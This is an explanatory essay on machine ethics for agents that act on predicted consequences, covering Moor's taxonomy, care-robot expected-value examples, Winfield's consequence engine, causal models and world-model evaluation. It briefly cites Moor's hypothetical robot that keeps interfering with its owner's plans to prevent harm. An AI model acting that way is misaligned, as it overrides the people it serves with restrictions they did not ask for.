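# Machine ethics for agents that act on predicted consequences

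## Machine ethics and the problem of limited foresight

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made an early case for the field in *Why Machine Ethics?*, when driverless trains and robot couriers in hospitals were the obvious examples. They used the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine designed to take ethical considerations into account when it chooses what to do. Such a machine need not be conscious or have free will. The three disagreed about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead regardless. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field and found 48 artificial moral agents, some of them working systems and others only descriptions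 detailed enough to build from.

Agents that judge actions by their outcomes have to predict those outcomes, and a poor prediction can lead to a bad decision even when the agent's values are excellent. Allen and colleagues illustrated this with a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, and perhaps nobody should blame an autonomous system that causes harm unknowingly, but this does little to help the person who gets hurt. They wrote that a system meant to minimise harm "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences".

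Allen encountered a small example himself. He drove from Texas to California without using his credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer flagged his account. A purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there, looks a lot like theft. The flag was reasonable given the computer's data, but it was mistaken, and a human employee removed it after hearing his story.

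### Three families of ethical theory

How much an agent needs to predict depends partly on the ethical theory its designers give it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. In the classic version, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of good minus bad, counting everyone.

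Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), most of them think some choices are wrong however good their effects.

Virtue ethicists ask which character traits make a person good, and they treat those traits as more basic than duties or outcomes (*Virtue Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

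Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate all three theories with one scene. Teenagers are harassing an elderly man on the subway, and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' amusement. A deontologist approves because she did her duty to help someone in distress, and a virtue ethicist approves because she showed benevolence and courage. The consequentialist's verdict depends much more on a forecast than the other two do. If her stepping in had made the teenagers violent, it might have done more harm than good.

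The other two families also need some prediction. A virtuous person needs practical wisdom to act well, which includes a sense of how an action is likely to affect the people involved. A deontologist who forbids intending a death but sometimes permits risking one has to know the risks.

Critics of consequentialism object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. The standard reply is that most consequentialists offer their theory as a criterion of rightness and do not expect anyone to apply it before acting, much as golfers do not calculate physical forces before a shot. This is a good reply for people, who can fall back on habits and intuitions, but it is less helpful to the designer of a robot, who must write some procedure for choosing. If that procedure compares outcomes, something must first predict them. A consequentialist designer who installs fixed rules instead must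 still predict what following those rules will cause.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A machine can have ethical effects without making ethical decisions. The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification in 2006 that the field still uses, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives a short version of it.

An *ethical impact agent* is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the need to exploit children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, has to hand out the right amount of money. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional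 robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, the standard example being a normal adult human.

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Although this is a rule, a robot can obey its second half only by predicting what will happen if it does nothing. Moor pointed out that a robot that took the law seriously might roam the world looking for harm to prevent, or keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

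Moor thought that machine ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, since full agency was too much to ask and implicit agency too little. *ApplE* (2025), a proposal for a structured vocabulary of ethical theories and events, still aims at an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Moor also called even a sophisticated explicit agent "futuristic", a description that now fits less well. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman (2025) asked the models about their ethical principles and gave them five classic moral dilemmas. Their judgments broadly converged, typically emphasising fairness and minimising harm, and the models could explain themselves in detail.

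It is disputed whether a detailed explanation makes a machine an explicit agent. Moor considered justifications the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence, but three authors who set out to repair his classification raised a serious objection to this view.

### Where implicit agency ends

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, accept that the distinction matters but object to how Moor draws it. He bases it on a machine's internal reasoning, which is hard to inspect in a complex and opaque system, and he never defines "ethical". They take the word to refer to a concrete set of expectations that people have of the machine, and they look for a test that an outside observer could apply. Justifications cannot serve as that test because several ethical theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, and a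 machine good at producing reasons might offer some for nearly anything it did, whatever had caused the behaviour.

Under their own test, a machine is an explicit ethical agent in a situation if it meets two conditions. First, observers must have a theory of which actions are ethical in that situation. That theory must partly predict what the machine does, and predict it better than any other known theory. Second, observers must be unable to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. A machine that fails the first condition is not ethical enough to count, and one whose maker can guarantee that it follows the theory is not autonomous enough.

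They illustrate this with a robotic floor cleaner whose maker cannot promise that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. If the maker labels the cleaner as unable to reason about toddlers and tells buyers to supervise it, the cleaner is at most an implicit agent, and people, perhaps the developers or the parents, are to blame for an accident. Suppose instead that the cleaner predicts the results of its possible choices and that, on the best theory of its behaviour, it avoids such accidents, though still without a guarantee. Then one can ask whether the machine had a good excuse for an accident. They think this changes the applicable law from product liability, which deals with defects, to something closer to a standard of due care.

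Formally, the actions open to the machine at a given moment can be judged by two standards. Standard α is the machine's own (in practice its developer's), and standard β encodes what people expect. Each standard permits some actions and treats some as ethically equivalent to one another. Some of the actions would be evidence of a malfunction, and β permits none of these.

- The machine is *implicitly* ethical if β also permits everything that α permits, if all the actions that α permits are equivalent under β, and if anything else the machine might do would be a malfunction.
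- The machine is *explicitly* ethical if α, whenever it permits an action, permits every action equivalent to it under β; if β never splits a group of actions that α treats as equivalent into permitted and forbidden ones; and if at least one available action is neither permitted under β nor a malfunction.

The last clause allows the machine to act wrongly without malfunctioning. It also means that no machine can be both kinds at once. If one were, it could take an action that is wrong but not a malfunction. In an implicit agent, every action outside α's permitted set is a malfunction, so α must permit this action. But β permits whatever α permits, so the action cannot be wrong, which is a contradiction.

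This version is tidier than Moor's, but its condition about guarantees makes the machine's status depend on what observers can prove about it. If engineers worked out every computation the floor cleaner could make and showed that it never pushes a toddler, the cleaner would drop from explicit to implicit even though its code hadn't changed. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this. Others may prefer Moor's concession in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

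On their view, a machine that receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates which action yields the most is only an implicit agent, no more an ethical reasoner than a pocket calculator. This holds even if the machine infers the numbers itself, as long as the inference involves no autonomy. But they count a person who is very bad at arithmetic and tries to apply utilitarian principles as an explicit utilitarian. This classification may be right, but it leaves out where the numbers come from, and two machines with identical values can still behave quite differently because one of them predicts better.

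### Forward models, horizons and expected value

An agent predicts the consequences of its actions with a *forward model*, or world model. Given the present state of the world and a candidate action, the model returns the state that would follow, or several possible states with a probability for each. Alan Winfield's robots use a forward model called a "consequence engine". *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes it as evaluating the outcomes of actions by simulation before the robot selects one. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) includes an example of another design, which represents the world, the possible actions and the probabilities of change as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of the state it is in.

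The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the agent predicts. With a horizon of one step, the agent considers only the immediate result of its action. A longer horizon can include delayed harms, but no horizon covers them all, because the consequences of an action have no obvious end. Tolmeijer and colleagues also raise the practical problem that some outcomes would have happened whatever the agent did. A sensible forecast therefore also covers the alternative actions, including the cautious ones.

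Forecasts are rarely certain, and *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) concludes that a machine built on explicit principles needs some way of handling uncertainty about outcomes. The usual way is to calculate an *expected value*. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

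Here *a* is the action, the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and V(o) is its value. The agent picks the action with the highest total. Decision theorists usually write "utility" for value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a case with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. The agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the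 outcomes rank.

### Two care robots

In an invented example, a care robot can either lift a patient out of bed now, which is worth 10, or call a nurse, which is worth 0. A fall adds −100 in either case. Nine patients in ten have normal blood pressure and a 0.02 risk of falling if the robot lifts them. One in ten has low blood pressure and a 0.32 risk. If the robot calls the nurse, every patient has a 0.02 risk of falling while waiting. The robot needs to predict only one step ahead.

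Robot S and Robot F are identical, including in their values, except that only Robot F can see blood pressure. Robot S can therefore only average over the patients it might be facing, which puts its estimate of the risk of lifting at 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

| What the robot knows | Risk of a fall if it lifts | Expected value of lifting | Expected value of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure unknown (S) | 0.05 | 10 − 5 = 5 | −2 |
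| Pressure normal (F) | 0.02 | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| Pressure low (F) | 0.32 | 10 − 32 = −22 | −2 |

Lifting a patient has a higher expected score than calling the nurse whenever the robot estimates the risk to be below 0.12. S's estimate is always below 0.12, so S lifts every patient and averages 5 points per patient. F lifts nine patients in ten, calls the nurse for the other one, and averages 7. Better foresight therefore raises the average by 2 points per patient without any improvement in the robot's ethics.

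One morning each robot comes to a patient with low blood pressure. F detects the low pressure, compares −22 with −2, and calls the nurse. S compares 5 with −2 and lifts its patient, who falls.

S calculated correctly, did not malfunction, and gave a fall at least as much weight as F did. F would also have lifted the patient if its sensor had failed that morning. But the patient would probably not have fallen if S had called the nurse, and somebody decided to send S onto the ward without a way to measure blood pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether the right act is the one that actually turns out best (objective rightness) or the one that was best given what the agent had reason to expect (subjective rightness). How much blame an agent deserves may also depend on what it could foresee.

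The example raises the question of how engineers should build agents that choose by predicted consequences, when the agents' predictions will always be limited and some will be much worse than others. Moral philosophers can also ask whether S and F should be judged by the same standard.

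## Predicting what an action will cause

Robot F did better than Robot S because it could measure blood pressure. A real care robot would also need something that turns the measurement into a forecast, and engineers have three main ways to build this. They can program a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, write equations for what causes what, or train a model on records of past actions and their results.

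Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, contrast simulation with what they call association, in which the robot stores which outcome goes with which action, in anything from a lookup table to a trained neural network. Association probably needs less computation, but a simulator can predict correctly in situations that the robot has never met and nobody thought to store.

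### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine that models both the robot and its surroundings. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and overrides it when necessary. It repeats four steps:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot and any other moving agents are and which way they are heading. The engine sets up its simulated world to match.
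2. The engine simulates each action that the robot could take next, returning to the same starting state every time.
3. An evaluator rates how dangerous each simulated result is for the robot and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A rule compares the ratings and passes the acceptable actions to the controller, which carries one out.

The simulated robot has to run the same control program as the real one so that it reacts the same way (Winfield, 2014, *Robots with Internal Models*).

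Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both approaching a hole in the ground. The robot can turn left, go straight ahead, turn right or stand still.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What the engine predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
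| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it returns the action least dangerous for the human. Here that is ahead right, because a bump is less dangerous for the human than a fall. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes the engine as specifying what the robot should not do. That description fits the first case better than the second, in which the rule can send the robot into a collision its ordinary controller would have avoided.

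In the experiments, a second wheeled robot stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole, which was only a marked-off square in the arena. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine restarted every half second, so each cycle could simulate 300 seconds of action. The team chose to simulate 10 seconds ahead, which let the robot compare about 30 actions per cycle, mostly moves to points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. A formula replaced the hand-written ratings. It drew the robot towards its goal and, more strongly, towards a stand-in robot in danger.

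Alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole every time. When the proxy headed for the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. This triggered the proxy's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole in every run.

The team then added a second proxy, with both proxies heading for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, reports that in 33 runs the robot rescued one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. Winfield saw on the videos that the robot failed because it "dithers". It starts towards one proxy, turns to the other almost at once, and ends up too late for both. Most of the successes came from small accidents of timing that made the engine detect one danger before the other.

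In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), Winfield, Blum and Liu attributed the dithering to the robot's lack of memory, since each cycle starts afresh. They thought that making the robot stick to its first decision would be "just as bad". Inaccurate forecasts may also contribute. Each simulation follows one action for 10 seconds, but the real robot may drop that action after half a second, so the engine predicts the two proxies' behaviour tolerably well but mispredicts its own robot's. The team could have added a rule for choosing between the proxies, but they declined because they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds rather than engineering ones.

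The engine also assumed that a proxy would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. That was slightly wrong, but restarting every half second kept the errors small. More seriously, the team had programmed the simulated world in advance, so the robot could not respond if its environment changed.

Simulation can also be too slow. Winfield mentions a complex humanoid, ECCE-Robot, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on workstation-grade hardware. At that rate, a 10-second forecast takes 40 seconds, so it would come too late to prevent a patient from falling within those 10 seconds. Designers can speed up the simulation by simplifying it, but they risk leaving out the detail that causes the harm.

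### Robots that take orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO humanoid robots and added spoken orders. One robot had an "ethical layer" that checked its behaviour about once a second, and another NAO stood in for the human. The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters could declare either dangerous.

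The robot guessed which table the proxy was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then considered up to five destinations for itself: the two tables and three points along the proxy's expected path. It dropped any that it could not reach before the proxy. For the rest it simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other. The safety of each robot depended on *d*, its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table:

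safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a safety score of 0.5 at 25 centimetres from the danger and about 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the proxy's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, meaning within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the layer used only that score. Otherwise, it took into account the robot's own safety and whether the robot was obeying its orders. It switched to a new destination only if that destination scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which kept noise from causing a switch.

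The four experiments tested whether the robot followed Asimov's laws in the right order of priority:

- The robot set out for dangerous table B while the proxy stood still and gave no order. It went to A instead.
- The proxy ordered it to go to dangerous table B, and it went.
- The proxy walked towards dangerous table A. The robot left its own route to B and blocked the proxy, although this brought it closer to the danger than the proxy was. Then it carried on to B.
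- The proxy ordered the robot to B and then walked towards dangerous table A. The robot stopped the proxy first and obeyed the order afterwards.

These successes were limited to a world with two tables where everybody walks in straight lines. The 2016 version also includes a test with two proxies walking towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. The robot went for the slower proxy, which was further from danger, when ideally it would have stopped the faster one first and then gone back for the slower one. The layer looked for the single destination with the best predicted total, so it never evaluated a plan with two rescues in sequence. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, and accepted that one could regard the behaviour as unethical.

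They proposed formal verification as the remedy, a mathematical check of everything the decision software could do. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) had already re-implemented the consequence engine with verification in mind. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a later check of a robot governed by Asimov's laws. They gave its decision program every possible ranking of two or three candidate tasks. Whenever the program chose a task that broke the third law, all the alternatives broke the first or second. Such a check is valuable, but it doesn't test whether the rankings are correct. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a patient will stay on her feet if lifted, a verified program will still choose to lift her.

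The predictions therefore depend heavily on how well the simulator models people. Vanderelst and Winfield think this model may be the hardest part to build, though they expect that a robot with a narrow job can manage with a narrow model. One of their examples is RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a person is while it lifts her from bed.

### Writing down what causes what

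A *structural causal model* leaves out most of the physics. It lists some variables and gives each a rule for working out its value from the variables that directly cause it, plus some random noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes these rules as assignments:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Pᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for everything outside the model that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms Uᵢ must be independent of one another. Running all the assignments in order produces one imaginary case, and repeating this many times produces a population.

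Judea Pearl's *do-operator* represents an action as a change to a model. His paper *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines do(x) as deleting the functions that normally determine X, the variable that the action sets, replacing them with the constant x, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The predicted effect of the action is given by the outcome's probabilities in the altered model.

A toy population from the textbook shows why the replacement matters. Half the people exercise, and they never become overweight or develop heart disease. Each of the others has a one in three chance of becoming overweight and an independent one in three chance of developing heart disease. The rate of heart disease in the whole population is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

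An overweight person in this population never exercises, so their chance of heart disease is 1/3. If an agent made everybody overweight, the assignment for weight would become "overweight", but the assignments for exercise and heart disease would stay the same, and the rate of heart disease would still be 1/6. In symbols, P(disease | overweight) = 1/3 while P(disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6. Being overweight is a sign of not exercising, but it doesn't cause heart disease in this example. An agent that had only observed the population might wrongly conclude that it doubles the risk. Statisticians call a relationship *confounded* when observing a variable and setting it give different probabilities for the outcome.

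The same mistake could put a care robot's patients at risk. Suppose Robot S moves to a ward where half the patients have low blood pressure, and learns the risk of lifting from the ward's records. The nurses there measured blood pressure and lifted only patients whose pressure was normal, but they didn't record the measurements. The records show a fall after 2 lifts in 100, so S calculates the expected value of lifting as 10 − 2 = 8 and lifts everyone. The risk of a fall is 0.02 for patients with normal pressure and 0.32 for those with low pressure, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.17, and the true expected value is 10 − 17 = −7. Calling a nurse is worth −2, so S would do better to call one every time, even though it has the right values and an accurate summary of the records.

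Had the nurses recorded blood pressure and sometimes lifted patients with low pressure, a designer could have corrected the estimate with the *adjustment formula*:

P(fall | do(lift)) = Σ P(fall | lift, b) × P(b)

The formula takes the rate of falls after lifts within each blood pressure group *b*, weights it by the group's share of all patients, including those nobody lifted, and adds the results. It works here because blood pressure is the only thing that influenced both the nurses' decisions and the falls. Establishing this requires knowledge of how the ward works, because the records alone are not enough.

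### The house that would not evacuate

Machine ethicists have built explicit causal models into software. Designers use the software library HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agent) to describe a situation as a causal model. The program then checks the model against ethical principles written as logical formulas, as *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) explains.

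Dennis and Fisher re-implemented HERA in a system called Juno and tried it on a smart home with a fire inside at night. The causal model had four rules:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house tries to evacuate them and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

The designers gave safety a value of 10 and lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating everyone has a total value of 9, so a robot that maximised total value would do it. Juno instead applied the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. To test whether the lights were a means, it performed an intervention on its model, setting "lights on" to false and removing the rule that determined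 it. In the altered model nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Juno ruled the rescue out because the lights were a cause of it and had a negative value.

The house predicted the consequences correctly. The fault was a small, easily missed choice in the causal model, and the team that built Juno could not agree on how to resolve it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on. The bad effect would then be a by-product of the rescue instead of a means to it, so the principle would allow the rescue. The physical facts are the same in both versions, which is a good reason to be careful with causal models that look obvious, particularly when the agent's ethics depend on which effects are means.

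HERA also requires a person to write the causal model beforehand, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objects that the agent cannot revise the model when it encounters new information or a new environment.

### Learning the effects of actions from data

A learned forward model can in principle revise itself. Its designers collect many records of a state, an action and the state that followed, then train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and the action. To predict several steps ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors can build up.

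*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives two conditions that records generally have to meet before a model can learn the effects of actions from them, and the ward nurses' records meet neither. The records must include everything that influences both the choice of action and what happens next, and they must contain enough examples of the actions that the agent will consider.

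*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses pairs of tiny worlds to prove that more data of the same kind would not help. In one pair, a demonstrator sees a coin toss that nobody records, and presses a button exactly when the coin lands heads. In the first world, pressing the button lights a lamp, while in the second the lamp lights whenever the coin lands heads. Both worlds produce identical records, with the lamp lit after every press and dark otherwise, so even the best possible learner could not tell from the records which world it was in. But if a robot presses the button whatever the coin shows, the lamp always lights in the first world and lights only half the time in the second.

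When records meet the conditions, an ordinary network can learn the effects of actions without any built-in causal structure. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, asked whether adding that structure still helps. His motivating example is a coding agent whose valid change to a database silently removes a safeguard that other services depend on. He tested the idea on randomly generated causal systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20, where he could calculate the true result of every action.

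All the models Madapathi compared worked inside the same planner. For each candidate action, the planner predicts the next three steps, assuming the action is taken at the first step and nothing is done afterwards. It discards any candidate predicted to push a designated safety variable over its limit. It then picks the remaining candidate that does most for a goal, or defers if none remains. Most of the harm in these systems is indirect, because Madapathi chose the variable with the most upstream causes as the safety variable. In a quarter of the 300 test episodes for each system, every candidate was unsafe, so deferring was correct.

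His structured model has a small network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into it. An action overrides the variable it sets, as the do-operator does. The three rival models take the action as one more input to a single network. Madapathi scored each planner by its excess safety violations, on a scale where 0 is a planner that knows the true system and 1 is a planner that predicts no change at all. On one of the 10-variable systems, for example, those two planners chose unsafe actions in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes. The structured model did so in 7.6%, a score of about 0.11. The averages were higher:

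| Variables in the system | Variables set by each action | Structured model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One, as in training | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | Two, never seen in training | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 | One, as in training | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 | Two, never seen in training | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row is within the noise, since the structured model won only 8 of 15 matched comparisons. The 20-variable results rest on just two systems. The second row is stronger evidence, because the structured model won at least 13 of 15 comparisons against every alternative. That result also makes sense, because a model that has learned each mechanism separately can combine them to predict the effects of an action it has never tried. On the 10-variable systems, the structured model reached the goal in 73% of episodes, close to the maximum possible of 75%, so it did not gain its safety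 by deferring more often.

Much of the rivals' poor performance came from how they handled actions. Madapathi also ran them with a correction that predicts the next state without the action, then overwrites the variables the action sets. This alone cut one rival's score from 0.49 to 0.38. The table's figures for the best rival include the correction.

The structured model did worse than all its rivals when it had to learn its own variables, using an encoder that turned the observations into hidden "latent" factors. Its score rose to 0.68 on the 10-variable systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, where higher is worse. An action on the third observed variable was applied to the third latent factor, but nothing in training had made the two correspond. The model's one-step predictions on the smaller systems were still about as good as its rivals', so checking only those would not have revealed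 the problem.

Madapathi has withdrawn an earlier claim that his approach cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Re-examination showed that the earlier model had learned no causal links. The test didn't require any, because each action directly set the safety variable or the goal variable. The unsafe values also lay outside the range used in training, which is where the Transformer failed. When the values were moved inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

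The corrected results are more believable and much more modest. Every system is synthetic and follows the kind of equation that the structured model assumes, so these tests are close to the best case for that model. Even when Madapathi supplied the true causal links, the score was 0.24 on the smaller systems and 0.34 on the larger ones, because the model still had to learn the strength of each effect from noisy data. The planner also treated each prediction as certain, and might have done better with a safety margin. Deferring was always safe in these tests, but in practice a patient can fall while waiting for the nurse.

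### Checking that a model has learned what actions do

A forward model can predict what happens next accurately and still be bad at predicting what difference an action makes. If a robot arm usually follows a similar path, a model can do well by predicting that path and mostly ignoring the action. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) proposes a way to measure this problem.

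They start a simulated robot arm twice from the same state, changing its first action slightly the second time. The difference between the two results, Δ, is the true effect of the change. The learned model makes the same pair of predictions, which gives a predicted effect Δ̂. The error is the size of the gap relative to the true effect:

error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the change scores 1. A score above 1 is worse than ignoring the change. Averages give more weight to cases where the change had a large effect.

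The team took an existing world model for robot control, TD-MPC2, and retrained only the part that predicts what happens next, using three sets of 100,000 interactions. One set came from an expert controller, another from the expert with random noise added to its actions, and the third from an even sweep of the workspace. The two tasks were pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into the side of a box.

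| Task | Steps ahead | Expert data | Expert data with noise | Even sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Push | 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.28 |
| Push | 10 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 3.65 |
| Peg | 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Peg | 5 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Peg | 10 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 |

The peg task gives the clearest result. One step ahead, the models trained on expert data with and without noise predicted where things would be equally well, each with an error of 0.025. But the model trained without noise was clearly worse at predicting the effect of an action different from the expert's, with an error of 0.89 against 0.65, because the expert's data contained few examples of other actions. Results on the push task were mixed, as noise helped at five steps but hurt at one and ten.

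At ten steps, every model scored above 1 on the peg task, meaning that its predictions of a changed action's effect were worse than predicting no effect. These errors matter because looking further ahead is supposed to reveal delayed harms. About 0.2 of the measured error on this task comes from the method of reading positions out of the model. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a similar result on Cheetah, a simulated running task, where three trained models' predictions of effects five steps ahead were also worse than predicting no effect. Across TD-MPC2 models of different sizes, Vakalis also found that errors about the effects of actions could grow, and performance could fall, while reward predictions stayed accurate.

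Gaggar and colleagues can run their test only in simulation, because it requires returning the world to exactly the same state. They also leave open how closely the score tracks an agent's success at planning. The test is still relevant to designers of ethical agents, because an agent that compares actions by their consequences relies on the differences between those consequences.

Adding noise to a robot's actions is harmless when it is pushing a simulated cube, but it is a poor way to learn about patients. Robot S would eventually learn the true risk on its new ward, because it lifts everyone and so the nurses' selection doesn't affect its records, but it would drop people in the process. Its designers would do better to get the figure from a simulator, or from someone who already knows how low blood pressure affects a patient who stands up.

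## Valuing predicted outcomes and choosing an action

After a robot predicts the outcome of each action it could take, it must assign values to those outcomes and use those values to choose an action. Its designers specify how it does both, and a small decision about either step can change its behaviour as much as a better forecast would.

### Jeremy's moral arithmetic

Hedonistic act utilitarianism totals the pleasure and displeasure that each action would produce. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe Jeremy, a program they first presented in 2005 that follows this theory. Jeremy has no forward model, so its user predicts the outcomes of each action and the program calculates the totals.

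For each person an action would affect, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, which Jeremy scores from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The user also picks a likelihood, which counts as 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person *i* and adds up the results:

net pleasure = Σ pleasureᵢ × likelihoodᵢ

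Suppose Ruth, who lives in a care home, wants to watch a loud film tonight near the rooms where Sam and Tessa sleep. She could instead watch it tomorrow afternoon, when Tessa might join her.

| Person | Film tonight | Film tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Sam | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Tessa | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Jeremy recommends tomorrow. If the user had thought Sam "not very likely" to wake up, tonight's total would also have been 1.0, and Jeremy would have presented both actions as right. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a fuller calculation that also multiplies by how long the pleasure lasts.

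Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine might follow this theory better than people do, because it can do the arithmetic strictly and would not favour friends. They still abandoned the theory, because it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* gives a milder example, humiliating one person for everyone else's pleasure. On Jeremy's scale, a victim who will very likely find this very displeasurable contributes −1.6, and three onlookers who will very likely find it somewhat pleasurable together contribute 2.4, so Jeremy would recommend it.

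*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the team's next program, W.D., which balanced several duties instead of obeying a single one. The program drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, so Anderson and colleagues built a medical adviser, MedEthEx, that learns this from ethicists' verdicts. It advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Four training cases were enough for it to learn a principle covering all 18 possible cases.

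In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his religion forbids it. The ethicists would accept his decision. Like Jeremy, MedEthEx needs forecasts, because its lowest score for the duty to avoid harm means an action will *likely* cause severe harm that somebody could have prevented.

### Preferences and thresholds

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argues that machines should maximise the satisfaction of preferences. He thinks it is impossible to define pleasure or pain for every kind of agent without relying on what the agent prefers.

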